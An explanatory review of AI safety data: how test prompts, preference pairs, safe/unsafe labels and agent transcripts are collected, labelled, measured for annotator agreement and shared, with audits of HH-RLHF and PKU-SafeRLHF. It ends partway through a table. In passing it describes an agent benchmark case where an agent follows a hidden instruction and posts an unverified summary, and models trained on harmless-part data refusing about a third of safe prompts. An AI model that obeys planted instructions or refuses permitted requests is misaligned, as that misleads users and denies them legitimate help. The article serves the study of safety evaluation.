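# Data for AI safety: how it is collected, labelled and shared, and what goes wrong

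## What safety data are and how a label is made

Safety data are examples that developers and researchers use to train AI systems to avoid harmful behaviour, or to test or monitor them for it. Most concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write text in reply to a request, or prompt. A developer who wants a model to refuse to give instructions for making a bomb but still help with chemistry homework needs examples of both kinds of request, and someone has to mark which is which. That mark is called a label, the person who makes it is an annotator, and a collection of such examples is a safety dataset.

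Developers train models on labels and then test the models against other labels, often made under the same rules. A model can therefore learn a mistake in the rules, and the test may not reveal it.

### Six kinds of data

The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind | Example | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts and red-teaming dialogues | "How do I open a locked front door without the key?" | Measuring how often a model gives a harmful answer |
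| Preference pairs | Two answers about a headache, with a note that the one advising a doctor's visit is better | Training a model towards the better answer |
| Safe/unsafe labels | "Write a poem about rain": safe | Training filters that screen prompts and answers |
| Logs of real conversations | A user asks for a cover letter, then pastes in a home address | Learning what people ask and how models reply |
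| Agent transcripts | An assistant opens a calendar, reads an invitation and deletes the wrong meeting | Finding harmful actions in long tasks |
| Reports of incidents or threats | "The booking assistant cancelled forty appointments it should have confirmed" | Finding failures that testing missed, and warning others |

Every model gets the same test prompts, which makes scores comparable. Red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a model behave badly to find its faults, can change their approach when the first attempt fails. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 24,000 fixed prompts in 12 hazard categories, which the non-profit MLCommons uses to grade chatbots. Some prompts imitate a user who asks outright, and others imitate a user who offers a pretext, such as being a safety researcher. None imitates an expert who adapts an attack to the model's replies,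 so a good grade is weak evidence that the model would resist such an attacker.

Safe/unsafe labels are mostly used to build safety classifiers, which are models that mark prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Some datasets use more than two grades. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators rated prompts on a four-point harm scale. The published samples include the line "This character has a magical hourglass that stops the aging process."

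An agent is a model that acts through tools such as email, a web browser or a command line. Its transcript records the user's requests, the model's replies, each use of a tool and whatever the tool returned. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that encounters a hidden instruction, skips a check and posts an unverified summary to the chat service Discord. The paper's 1,000 simulated transcripts average nine turns. Each transcript gets one verdict as a whole, because the danger may lie in how an early step affects a later one.

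Logs of real conversations show how people use chatbots, which invented prompts do not. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025), a review of open safety datasets, concludes that most test sets fail to reflect this use and points to collections of real chats such as WildChat as a remedy. Incident reports record harm that somebody has already noticed. They need not come from the company concerned. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), for example, collects them from social-media commentary.

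The same text can serve as more than one kind of safety data. A logged question becomes a test prompt when a researcher gives it to a new model, and a red-teaming dialogue becomes training data once an annotator has labelled it.

### One prompt from source to release

Either a tenant who has lost a key or a burglar could type the prompt about the locked front door. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the chipmaker NVIDIA built a dataset of 34,248 items for training safety classifiers. The team's procedure is a good guide to how the prompt would be handled.

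The NVIDIA team took its prompts from four older datasets, including a collection of conversations published by the AI company Anthropic. It then had an early open model, Mistral-7B, answer them. Mistral-7B complied with many harmful requests, which gave the annotators harmful answers to label. Newer models refuse such requests and would have produced few harmful answers. To balance the set, the team had another model write 5,200 refusals. The answers are synthetic data, meaning that a model wrote them rather than a person.

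Other organisations buy prompts. MLCommons considered more than 25 suppliers for AILUMINATE, invited six to make full proposals and hired three, on condition that the prompts were new and that MLCommons would own them. Röttger and colleagues found that academics often write prompts themselves, while others fill in sentence templates, have a model generate the text or pay crowdworkers, who do small tasks through an online platform.

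Before anyone labels the lock prompt, the organisers write down what counts as unsafe. The NVIDIA rules define 12 categories of hazard, with conditions for including and excluding a text and examples of hard cases. An annotator may also choose "Safe", "Other" with a description in free text, or "Needs Caution" when the context leaves it unclear whether the text is safe, as in the instructions' example, "Off-course you want to hurt me!" The rules in *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), written for a test set at the Chinese company Tencent, define each label and list the principles behind it, the behaviour that violates it and the behaviour that it permits. A model drafted the labels from 204 provisions in public guidelines, and the company's safety experts revised the draft.

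Two datasets can label the same text differently without anyone making a mistake, because their annotators follow different rules. An NVIDIA annotator who is unsure about the lock prompt marks it "Needs Caution". An annotator following the MLCommons rules judges only the answer, gives ambiguous cases the benefit of the doubt, and accepts common knowledge unless the user has shown malice. Under those rules, advice to call a locksmith is clearly acceptable.

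Annotators then label the data. NVIDIA used 12 annotators and asked for at least three labels on each item. At three labels each, the 86,736 labels would cover about 28,900 items, some 5,300 fewer than the finished set contains. The 5,200 model-written refusals probably explain most of the gap. MLCommons hired two companies to label answers, with three raters per answer. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of preference pairs about general helpfulness, Scale AI and Translated found and managed the annotators.

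Crowd platforms offer less supervision, so researchers filter the workers. For *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021), an early dataset, workers needed 1,000 approved tasks and a 98% approval rate, had to pass easy test questions hidden among the real ones, and earned about 25 US dollars an hour. Small academic projects may use two people, as *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) did. Both had graduate-level experience in language research, and they worked under the rule that an answer may discuss a danger as long as it does not recommend or normalise it. When there is too much material for people to read, models screen it first. *AICompanionBench* (2026) used models to screen conversations between people and AI companions, and a single trained annotator then labelled the 2,123 that remained. With this method, people may never see harm that the models miss.

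It also matters how much text each label covers. To limit the work, NVIDIA's annotators gave each exchange a single label. When an exchange was labelled unsafe, the label did not show whether the answer had made things worse or had been a refusal, so three AI models voted on a separate label for the answer. A classifier trained only on the whole-exchange labels was close to guessing when it judged answers. Its F1 scores (which combine false alarms and misses, with a maximum of 1) were 0.51 and 0.52 on two tests, compared with 0.75 or more when it was trained with the separate labels.

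Suppose three annotators mark the lock prompt "Safe", "Needs Caution" and "Criminal Planning". A majority vote labels the prompt safe if "Needs Caution" counts as safe, and unsafe otherwise. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues counted it as safe in their experiments, but noted that the opposite choice might suit a business product. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) later reused the data, took its own majority vote and resolved ties as unsafe.

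Voting is only one way to settle disagreements between annotators. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, the two annotators settled theirs by discussion. In *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 bilingual annotators labelled answers in South Asian languages, and a senior reviewer made the final decision. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) uses a more elaborate procedure. A lead adjudicator and a model each propose a solution to a disputed case, and three annotators who had not labelled it vote without knowing who made each proposal. This guards against deference to the adjudicator or the model, but it requires five or more judgements on one item.

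The right method depends on why the annotators disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three causes: annotators doing the task wrong, such as judging the prompt instead of the answer; rules that don't settle the case; and differences in values, for instance about frank information on sex. A vote corrects careless errors reasonably well, but it hides gaps in the rules, and where values differ it records the view of the majority on the team.

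The next step is to document the data. MLCommons required its suppliers to state for every prompt what sort of user it imitates, its original language, and whether a model had written or translated any part of it. Provenance is the record of where data came from, who changed them and under what rights. Later users depend on it to tell, for example, whether a question came from a real burglar or from a model imitating one.

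Open release is sensible for training data, and NVIDIA published AEGIS2.0 under a licence that allows commercial use with credit. But a test loses its value once developers can train on it, so MLCommons keeps secret the 12,000 AILUMINATE prompts that decide the grades and holds more in reserve. It publishes a tenth of a separate set of 12,000 practice prompts and supplies the rest on request.

Labels remain provisional even after a dataset is released. *Paved with True Intents* relabelled prompts from an older dataset, WildGuardMix, and 27.5% of them changed from safe to unsafe or the reverse. The figure does not show which set of labels was right.

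### From preference pairs to a reward model

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one labelled better (chosen) and the other worse (rejected). Annotators can find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to give one a mark out of ten. Developers use many thousands of pairs to train a reward model, which can score any answer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

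The link between pairs and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for ranking things by paired comparison. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing.

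Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices that annotators made. For each pair, the computer calculates a penalty, $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, and shifts the scores to reduce it. The shift is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gave to the labelled choice. Suppose a pair is easy, and the model already scores the better answer two points higher. That quantity is then 0.12 for a correct label and 0.88 for a reversed one, so the reversed label shifts the scores about seven times as much, in the wrong direction.

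The formula also cannot represent disagreement among annotators or the case where both answers are bad. If seven in ten annotators prefer answer A, the best fit gives A a lead of 0.85 points, whether all ten found the choice close or three of them objected strongly. If both answers are dangerous, one still has to be chosen as better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* dealt with both problems by deleting data. It dropped any item that even one annotator had marked as having no valid answer. Each remaining item had three to five labels, of which it kept the three closest to one another, and it removed the item if those three were still far apart. This gives cleaner data, but the reward model learns least about questions on which people strongly disagree.

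### How much annotators agree

Safety labels can seldom be checked against a known correct answer, so researchers judge them largely by inter-annotator agreement, which is how often annotators give the same item the same label. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, which was about 74% for AEGIS2.0. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), where several people labelled the same agent transcripts, it ranged from 49.6% on how helpful the agent had been to 98.6% on whether it had misused a tool. Agreement on how risky its use of tools was reached 91.5%. Percentage agreement overstates how reliable labels are when one label is rare, because annotators who mark almost everything as safe will agree most of the time whatever they read.

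Suppose that two annotators each call 10 of 100 prompts unsafe, and coincide on 5.

| | Second annotator: unsafe | Second annotator: safe |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: unsafe | 5 | 5 |
| First annotator: safe | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 5 + 85 prompts, or 90%. Had each of them picked 10 prompts blindly, they would both have said "unsafe" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of prompts and both "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so chance alone gives 82%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that the annotators actually filled:

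$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{0.18} = 0.44$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If each annotator had labelled half the prompts unsafe, the agreement expected by chance would have been 50%, and the same 90% observed agreement would have produced a kappa of 0.80.

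*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives 0.60 as a common threshold for strong agreement but says many texts require 0.80. Agreement on safety labels is often below 0.80 and sometimes below 0.60. The 2021 crowdworkers had an overall agreement of 0.37, and the two academics in *Detecting Is Not Resolving* reached 0.66 on safety, using a calibration set of 45 answers.

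Kappa compares two annotators. For larger groups, researchers commonly use Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can be calculated even when some labels are missing, and on a graded scale it can give small disagreements less weight than large ones. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa and percentage agreement, since each can mislead on its own.

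Researchers disagree about what a low kappa means when harmful items are rare. If one of two annotators marks everything as safe, observed agreement equals chance agreement, so kappa is zero however often the two agree. *Move Fast and Mend Things* had a similar problem because nearly every item was marked correct, and it relied on percentage agreement and another statistic, Gwet's AC1, to argue that its annotators were consistent. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents, likewise attributes most of its negative kappa values to the rarity of violations. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* takes the opposite view of a similar pattern among AI labellers, arguing that they agreed often because nearly every answer was negative, and did not agree on which answers were the exceptions. For safety data the second interpretation is usually more useful, because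 the rare items are the reason for collecting the data. In the worked example, the annotators agreed on 90% of all prompts, but on only 5 of the 15 that at least one of them flagged.

Annotators can also agree on a wrong label. Label noise, meaning labels that differ from the ones the rules call for, can be random or follow a pattern, and annotators who share a misreading will make the same mistake. MLCommons had psychiatric experts at Stanford University examine answers about suicide and self-harm because an ordinary annotator might miss what was wrong with them. An audit is another check, though a limited one. Five reviewers went through all 1,000 transcripts of ATBench and changed 5 verdicts of safe or unsafe, but made 165 corrections to the labels for the source of the risk, the type of failure and the resulting harm. People correcting an existing label may be reluctant to change it,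 so the small number of changed verdicts is weaker evidence that the verdicts were right than agreement between two independent readings would be.

### Kinds of evidence

Reviews of published datasets can establish what exists, in which languages and under what licences, but not whether the labels are right. To check that, auditors have to re-examine individual items. By having many people rate the same conversation, researchers can separate careless mistakes from lasting differences of opinion. To find out whether faulty labels do any damage, researchers train otherwise similar models on better and worse data and compare how they behave.

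Records of real use show what people ask of AI systems, but researchers can study them only where users and companies allow it. Surveys and interviews are the main source on annotators' pay and working conditions, and they depend on who is willing to reply. Published agreements and disclosures show what companies share with one another and with governments, except for exchanges that both sides kept private. Legal texts set out what organisations may share, must report or may not hold. Checking whether organisations comply requires records of what they did.

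## What reviews of published datasets found

The broadest survey of open safety datasets is SafetyPrompts, for which Röttger and colleagues examined 144 datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. They began with a website listing 44 datasets they already knew, and advertised it on Twitter and Reddit. Other researchers suggested 51 more. The team then found another 49 by searching the references of the paper behind each dataset. A keyword search would have returned thousands of papers and still missed collections of toxic or biased text whose makers never used the word "safety". Their method favours datasets that other researchers know or cite, and the team expects to have missed some.

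The team included a dataset only if it consisted of text, worked as a prompt for a chatbot, and was free to download from GitHub or Hugging Face, two sites where people share code and data. It also had to deal explicitly with safety, which the team defined broadly to include social bias, toxic language, harmful advice, moral values, flattery, power-seeking and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The team excluded images, audio, code generation and tests of general ability. Two authors checked every candidate. For each dataset they recorded 23 facts about how its makers produced it, what the entries look like, what it is for, how to obtain it and where it appeared. They did not judge quality, because a dataset's usefulness, in their view, depends on its purpose.

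### Open datasets at the end of 2024

Of the 144 datasets, only 9 dated from 2020 or earlier, while 43 appeared in 2023 and 59 in 2024. Researchers made 112 of them (77.8%) purely for evaluation, and only 6 consisted of good conversations written for training. There was therefore much more data for measuring how often a model misbehaves than for training it to behave better.

English was the only language in 113 datasets (78.5%), and Chinese was the only one in another 10. One machine-translated dataset covered 106 languages, but the other 143 datasets together covered 31. A developer could therefore test a model thoroughly in English but find almost no data for testing it in most of the languages its users speak.

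Of the datasets, 70 (48.6%) were written by hand, in most cases by the researchers who published them. Such prompts show what a researcher thinks a dangerous request looks like. Very few datasets recorded people talking to a model in their own way. Templates were another common method, especially for testing bias. HolisticBias, for example, combines 26 sentence patterns with about 600 descriptions of people to produce some 460,000 test cases, but these cover a limited variety of situations.

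Of the 102 datasets published since 2023, 21 (20.6%) were fully synthetic, usually generated by a version of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. This is a cheap way to get prompts, but Röttger and colleagues doubted that it captures the messiness of real requests. Reuse of older datasets was growing faster. In 2024, 34 of the 59 new datasets (57.6%) took some or all of their content from older ones, up from 10 of 43 (23.3%) in 2023. Röttger and colleagues see this as a sign of a maturing field. Reuse also means that the number of datasets overstates the amount of independent evidence.

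Fifteen datasets (10.4%) had no licence, so users can't be sure whether they may copy or adapt the data. Another 15 had a licence that forbids commercial use. At least five teams added a licence when Röttger and colleagues wrote to them, so some of the omissions were probably oversights.

Developers used few of these datasets when they released models. The review examined the 29 model releases behind the top 50 entries on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, in July 2024. Developers had published safety test results for 16 of the releases, including results on open safety datasets for 13. They used 14 open datasets in total, six of them only once. The most popular was TruthfulQA, a 2022 test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and developers often presented it as a test of ability. The five most popular datasets all came from 2020 or 2022, although more than two thirds of the datasets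 in the review were newer. Some of the older ones test models by having them complete a sentence, which is not how people use chatbots.

For 11 of the 16 model releases with safety results, developers used private data that they did not describe. For three of these (Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Phi 3), they reported results only on that data. A review of open datasets cannot show whether the private ones are more varied or better labelled, or whether they share the same gaps.

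### What has changed since

Röttger and colleagues expected 2025 to set a new record for safety datasets, but *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) reports a decline. It catalogues 195 safety benchmarks (test sets with a scoring method) released between 2018 and 2026. By its count, new releases peaked at 57 in 2023, fell by 18% in 2024 and fell further in 2025. SafetyPrompts, however, shows a rise in 2024. The two lists have different rules for what to include, and the slowdown is uncertain.

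There is no sign that benchmarks in other languages are catching up with those in English. In Solanke's catalogue, 165 of the 195 benchmarks (85%) are only in English. Maintenance also looks poor, as the catalogue lists 137 of the GitHub repositories as stale. Benchmarks in the catalogue can also use the same name for different measurements. A "safety score" may be the share of cases in which a model did not reveal a secret, or a weighted average over its answers to medical questions, so comparing two such scores would be meaningless.

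Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only for risks their makers specified in advance, typically with fixed prompts. Only 72 (34%) specify which risks they leave out. In 166 (79%), the main result is a pass or fail rate, so a rude reply and a recipe for poison count equally as failures. Only 36 grade the severity of failures, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their grades.

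A pass rate also says nothing about how often people make the request in question. Yu and colleagues suggest a correction:

$$\text{estimated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of real requests of that kind}$$

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, using logs of real chats for the second term. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so its failure rate was about seven times as high for sexual content. Requests for sexual content were also over a hundred times as common. Multiplying the paper's figures gives about 11 unrefused requests per million for self-harm and 9,000 per million for sexual content. (The paper prints 1,200 for sexual content, which does not follow from its own inputs.) The correction accounts for frequency but not severity, and one bad answer about self-harm may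 matter more than many explicit stories.

SafetyPrompts did not treat agents as a separate category. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) identifies 40 safety benchmarks for agents, published between April 2023 and March 2026.

### Languages other than English

For *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (2026), Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues screened search results, the references of SafetyPrompts and the output of an AI search tool, read 68 papers in full and kept 43. The datasets in those papers cover 111 languages, but one dataset alone covers 107 of them. Chinese appears in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18. About 90% of the datasets include at least one of the languages with the most digital text and tools, and about 8% include a language with almost none.

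Many teams get their non-English prompts by machine-translating English ones. This can change the meaning or produce bad grammar, and even a perfect translation keeps the concerns of the original. A Hausa version of an American prompt will not mention the insults or political disputes that cause trouble in northern Nigeria. Combining datasets to fill the gaps is difficult, because one may have a single category of harm and another 44, and different datasets may use different names for the same harm. Only 30% of the datasets are described as including adversarial prompts, which are written to trick a model, and for many of the others it is unclear whether they include any.

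A dataset's list of languages does not show how good the data are in each one. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, examined data quality in Hausa, Swahili and French, which they chose to represent languages with few, some and many resources. They treated each language within a dataset as a separate "slice" and audited 25 slices (7 Hausa, 10 Swahili and 8 French) from 20 datasets and one re-test of an older set. For each slice, they filled in 31 fields and checked the answers against the paper's methods section, the online repository and the released files.

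The checks found several claims that were not true for the language in question. Descriptions of TukaBench, a set of prompts for attacking models in African languages, implied that native speakers had written the prompts. According to the paper's methods section, the authors wrote them in English, translated them by machine and had native speakers correct the translations. UbuntuGuard, a set of policies and conversations, is known as expert-written, but the experts wrote only the English material from which a model generated the rest. Both papers describe the process correctly, and the errors are in shorter descriptions of the kind that people repeat when they cite a dataset.

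The released files sometimes differed from the paper too. TukaBench describes 986 Hausa prompts, but its repository held 300. NaijaOffens advertised 17,150 labelled tweets that were never released, but the audit still counts it among the 20 datasets.

Only 6 of the 25 slices came with a published figure for agreement between annotators in that language. The figures were 0.75 and 0.66 for Hausa; 0.55, 0.55 and 0.13 for Swahili; and 0.47 for French. Some papers gave one number for all their languages together, which can hide low agreement in one of them, and others gave none. One Hausa dataset had no figure for a good reason, since measuring agreement means having more people read abusive posts. Onuoha and colleagues accept that reason but ask authors to state it. They attribute the 0.13 to a severity scale designed for comparing countries, which did not match distinctions that Kenyan annotators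 recognised. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by having the posts relabelled.

UbuntuGuard provides the reviews' best evidence that one language can get worse data than another even when a team treats both the same. The team put Hausa and Swahili through identical steps and scored the translations automatically, with 70 as the pass mark. Swahili policy documents scored 93.3 and Hausa ones 66.4. Hausa conversations also scored 93.3, so the problem was limited to the Hausa policy documents. The team released those documents anyway. In each language, one native speaker had checked 20 samples.

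A lack of resources does not explain all the gaps. The audit found no data of any kind on self-harm in Hausa, and no material on self-harm or sexual content originally written in Hausa or Swahili. But Swahili has original data on political misinformation and French has none, because researchers collected Swahili tweets around an election.

Onuoha and colleagues recommend that dataset makers report size, origin and agreement for every language, state the licence, and check that the release matches the paper. They ask model developers to stop citing the number of languages in a dataset as evidence of safety in any one of them. Conferences could require a table with a row per language, and funders could pay for conversations written by native speakers, since the only multi-turn safety data of the usual kind in Hausa or Swahili are synthetic. One weakness of the audit, acknowledged in the paper,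 is that one person graded each slice and nobody measured whether a second person would have given the same grades.

### How an old rule travels into a new dataset

Old datasets stay in use for years. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), a paper on small safety classifiers, lists among its public sources a set of toxic comments from 2018, Anthropic's red-teaming dialogues from 2022 and DiaSafety, the early crowdworker dataset with low agreement. Anyone who reuses the labels along with the text inherits every mistake in them. Relabelling removes that problem, but the data still reflects the original choices about which texts to include.

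The Swahili tweets in Onuoha and colleagues' audit are a good example. Two later datasets each combined an older corpus of Kenyan hate speech with tweets from AfriSenti, a collection of African-language tweets labelled for sentiment, and PolitiKweli, the election dataset. The two are AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset for African languages, and a political hate-speech dataset made by a team led by Onyango.

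| Dataset | What annotators marked | Where the Swahili tweets came from |
|---|---|---|
| AfriSenti | Sentiment | Twitter |
| PolitiKweli | Fake or factual | Twitter |
| AfriHate | Hateful, abusive or neutral | AfriSenti's negative tweets, PolitiKweli and the Kenyan corpus |
| Onyango's set | Political hate speech and its targets | AfriSenti, PolitiKweli and the Kenyan corpus |

AfriHate took only the AfriSenti tweets that annotators had marked as negative. A sarcastic slur marked as positive could not enter AfriHate this way, so the rule for judging sentiment also filtered hate speech. Some hate speech may have been removed even earlier. The audit notes that offensive content was deleted from one sentiment corpus during collection, and AfriSenti is the only sentiment corpus on its list. If the deletion affected the Swahili tweets, two hate-speech datasets drew on a source that had already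 lost much of its hate speech, though nobody has measured how much.

The overlap also affects testing, because a model tested on both AfriHate and Onyango's set is partly being tested twice on the same tweets. Counting the 101,014 items in Onyango's set as new would roughly quadruple the apparent amount of Swahili data in the audit. The one benefit is that a researcher could compare the labels that several teams gave the same tweets under different rules, to see how far a label depends on the rules and how far on the text.

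### What makers and developers disclose

The usual way to keep a dataset's history from being lost is a datasheet, a set of standard questions that the dataset's makers answer when they release it. Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021). The questions cover why the makers created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and what others should and should not use it for.

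*Lumen-bench* (2026), a test of how models with access to tools behave under social pressure in five languages, includes a completed datasheet. The datasheet gives the number of cases (648 per language for each version of the prompt) and states that all the content is synthetic. It also states that no bilingual person systematically reviewed the translations, which gives readers reason to be careful with a low score in any language but the original. The datasheet discourages uses other than safety research and audits, but the dataset's licence, CC BY 4.0, lets anyone use it for any purpose if they give credit.

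A datasheet is limited by what its makers know and are willing to disclose, and it usually describes the dataset as a whole. XTREMESPEECH has full documentation of this kind, yet it contains the slice with an agreement of 0.13. Neither datasheets nor reviews can show whether a particular label is right.

Companies disclose far less about the data behind their own models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the index, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. Thirty-four of the questions concern the resources used to build a model, and 20 of those are about data. These cover the five largest sources of newly written human data, the instructions given to the people who wrote it, and how much those people earn, where they live and what protections they have. Similar questions cover synthetic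 data and data from users.

The average score on these 34 questions was 9.2. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored 3 or less, and Mistral and Midjourney scored 0. At least one company scored all 34, so disclosure is possible. The only one of these questions that a large majority satisfied was who supplied their computing power. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. An outsider would need to know this before trusting a good result on a public safety dataset.

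The average score on all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The team replaced 55 of the questions, changed 36 and made several stricter, which may explain part of the fall. Companies also submitted fewer reports, 7 compared with 14 the year before, and the team had to search public documents for the other 6 companies. But some of the decline was real. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* notes that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. The Index covers all the data used to build a model, so a company could answer every question without disclosing which examples it used for safety.

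## What audits of preference labels found

Several teams have re-examined labels in two widely reused sets of preference pairs, HH-RLHF from Anthropic and PKU-SafeRLHF from Peking University. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements guide the training of a chatbot. The teams' figures for faulty labels vary widely, largely because they counted different things.

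### What "chosen" means

HH-RLHF dates from 2022 and contains 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. "HH" stands for "helpful and harmless", and Anthropic collected a separate part for each aim. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) describes how crowdworkers chatted with a model and compared two answers at a time. For the helpful part, they asked for advice or assistance and picked the more helpful answer, taking accuracy and completeness into account. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful of the two, so the answer labelled "chosen" in this part is the one they did not pick. Picking the more harmful answer also steered the conversation towards more harm, according to *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026).

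Anthropic gave the crowdworkers no definition of harm because it wanted varied material. Some asked about violent crime, and another asked, "If you were eating alphabet soup, what would you write?"

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, used models to write most of their 44,600 prompts and small models from Meta's Llama family to answer them. More than 28 annotators worked with an AI labeller, which *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) identifies as OpenAI's GPT-4. They marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. They also compared answers in pairs, once for helpfulness and once for harm, so an answer could win one comparison and lose the other.

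| Data | What the annotator decided | Which answer comes out on top |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpful part | Which answer is more helpful | The more helpful one, which may be unsafe |
| HH-RLHF, harmless part | Which answer is more harmful | The other one, which may also be harmful |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness | Which answer is more helpful | The more helpful one, leaving harm aside |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harm | Which answer is more harmful | The more harmful one, in the paper's notation |
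| PKU-SafeRLHF, single preference | Which answer is better overall | The better compromise between the two aims |

A developer who overlooked the fourth row and used those pairs for ordinary preference training would teach a model to prefer harm.

All these labels compare two answers, so the chosen answer can still be unsafe. Suppose a burglar asks how to open a lock, and both answers explain it but one leaves out a step. The incomplete answer is correctly labelled less harmful, but anyone who reads "chosen" as "safe" will train a model on burglary instructions. HH-RLHF has only comparisons, while PKU-SafeRLHF also labels whether each answer is safe, regardless of the alternative.

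### Few pairs contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, measured how often the absolute reading holds, with the chosen answer safe and the rejected one unsafe. They needed such pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label every answer as safe or unsafe in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 pairs from the single-exchange conversations in HH-RLHF.

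Of the 92,840 pairs, 10,931 (11.8%) met the requirement: 6,962 from PKU-SafeRLHF (16.0%) and 3,969 from HH-RLHF (8.0%). The two datasets failed for opposite reasons. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of chosen answers were unsafe, and in HH-RLHF, 87.2% of rejected answers were safe. The other combinations follow from the published percentages by subtraction:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | PKU-SafeRLHF pairs | HH-RLHF pairs |
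|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

The label favours the less safe answer only in the last row. Kumar and colleagues call the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF "effectively inverted", but by their own figures this is true of about 0.3% of the pairs. In most of the others, both answers are unsafe, and the annotators may well have picked the less harmful one. Pairs of safe answers in HH-RLHF are not a fault either, since about 73% of the data comes from the helpful part and much of it concerns topics such as cooking. The 88% of pairs that the filter removed were unsuitable for one kind of training, but not necessarily mislabelled.

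The filter's policy covered dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment, but the PKU annotators also looked for other harms, such as copyright infringement and environmental damage. When Kumar and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with human labels on 200 answers to test prompts, the two agreed on 93%. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini had labelled an unsafe answer as safe. They did not run this check on the preference pairs. For PKU-SafeRLHF, an easy way to do it would be to compare the filter's labels with the dataset's own safety labels.

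### What HH-RLHF contains and what models learn from it

Chehbouni and colleagues read a random tenth of the chosen answers in the harmless part of the data, about 4,200, and sorted them into three groups without questioning the crowdworkers' idea of harm. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused or explained why the request was harmful. (The match with the 11.8% in Kumar and colleagues' paper is a coincidence.) Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were chosen because the alternative was worse.

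The share of chosen answers in HH-RLHF found to be unsafe, 6.6%, is lower than the hand count suggests, which may be partly because it covers both parts of the dataset. If every chosen answer in the helpful part were safe, the hand count would imply that about 12% of all chosen answers were harmful. The remaining gap could come from the different standards or from the restriction to single exchanges. The hand count is also uncertain because only one person read each answer.

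The audit also found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were much more common in the harmless part, among slurs and talk of crime, while "old", "young" and "American" were much more common in the helpful part. A model could learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of danger.

To test this, Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, three small, older models with little or no previous safety training. Each was trained on only the helpful part of HH-RLHF, on all of it, or on a version without any prompt that contained one of 50 identity terms. The team then tested the models on XSTest, which contains unsafe prompts and safe prompts that only sound dangerous.

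| Model | Training data | Refused unsafe prompts | Refused safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful part | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | All of HH-RLHF | 61.2% | 33.7% |
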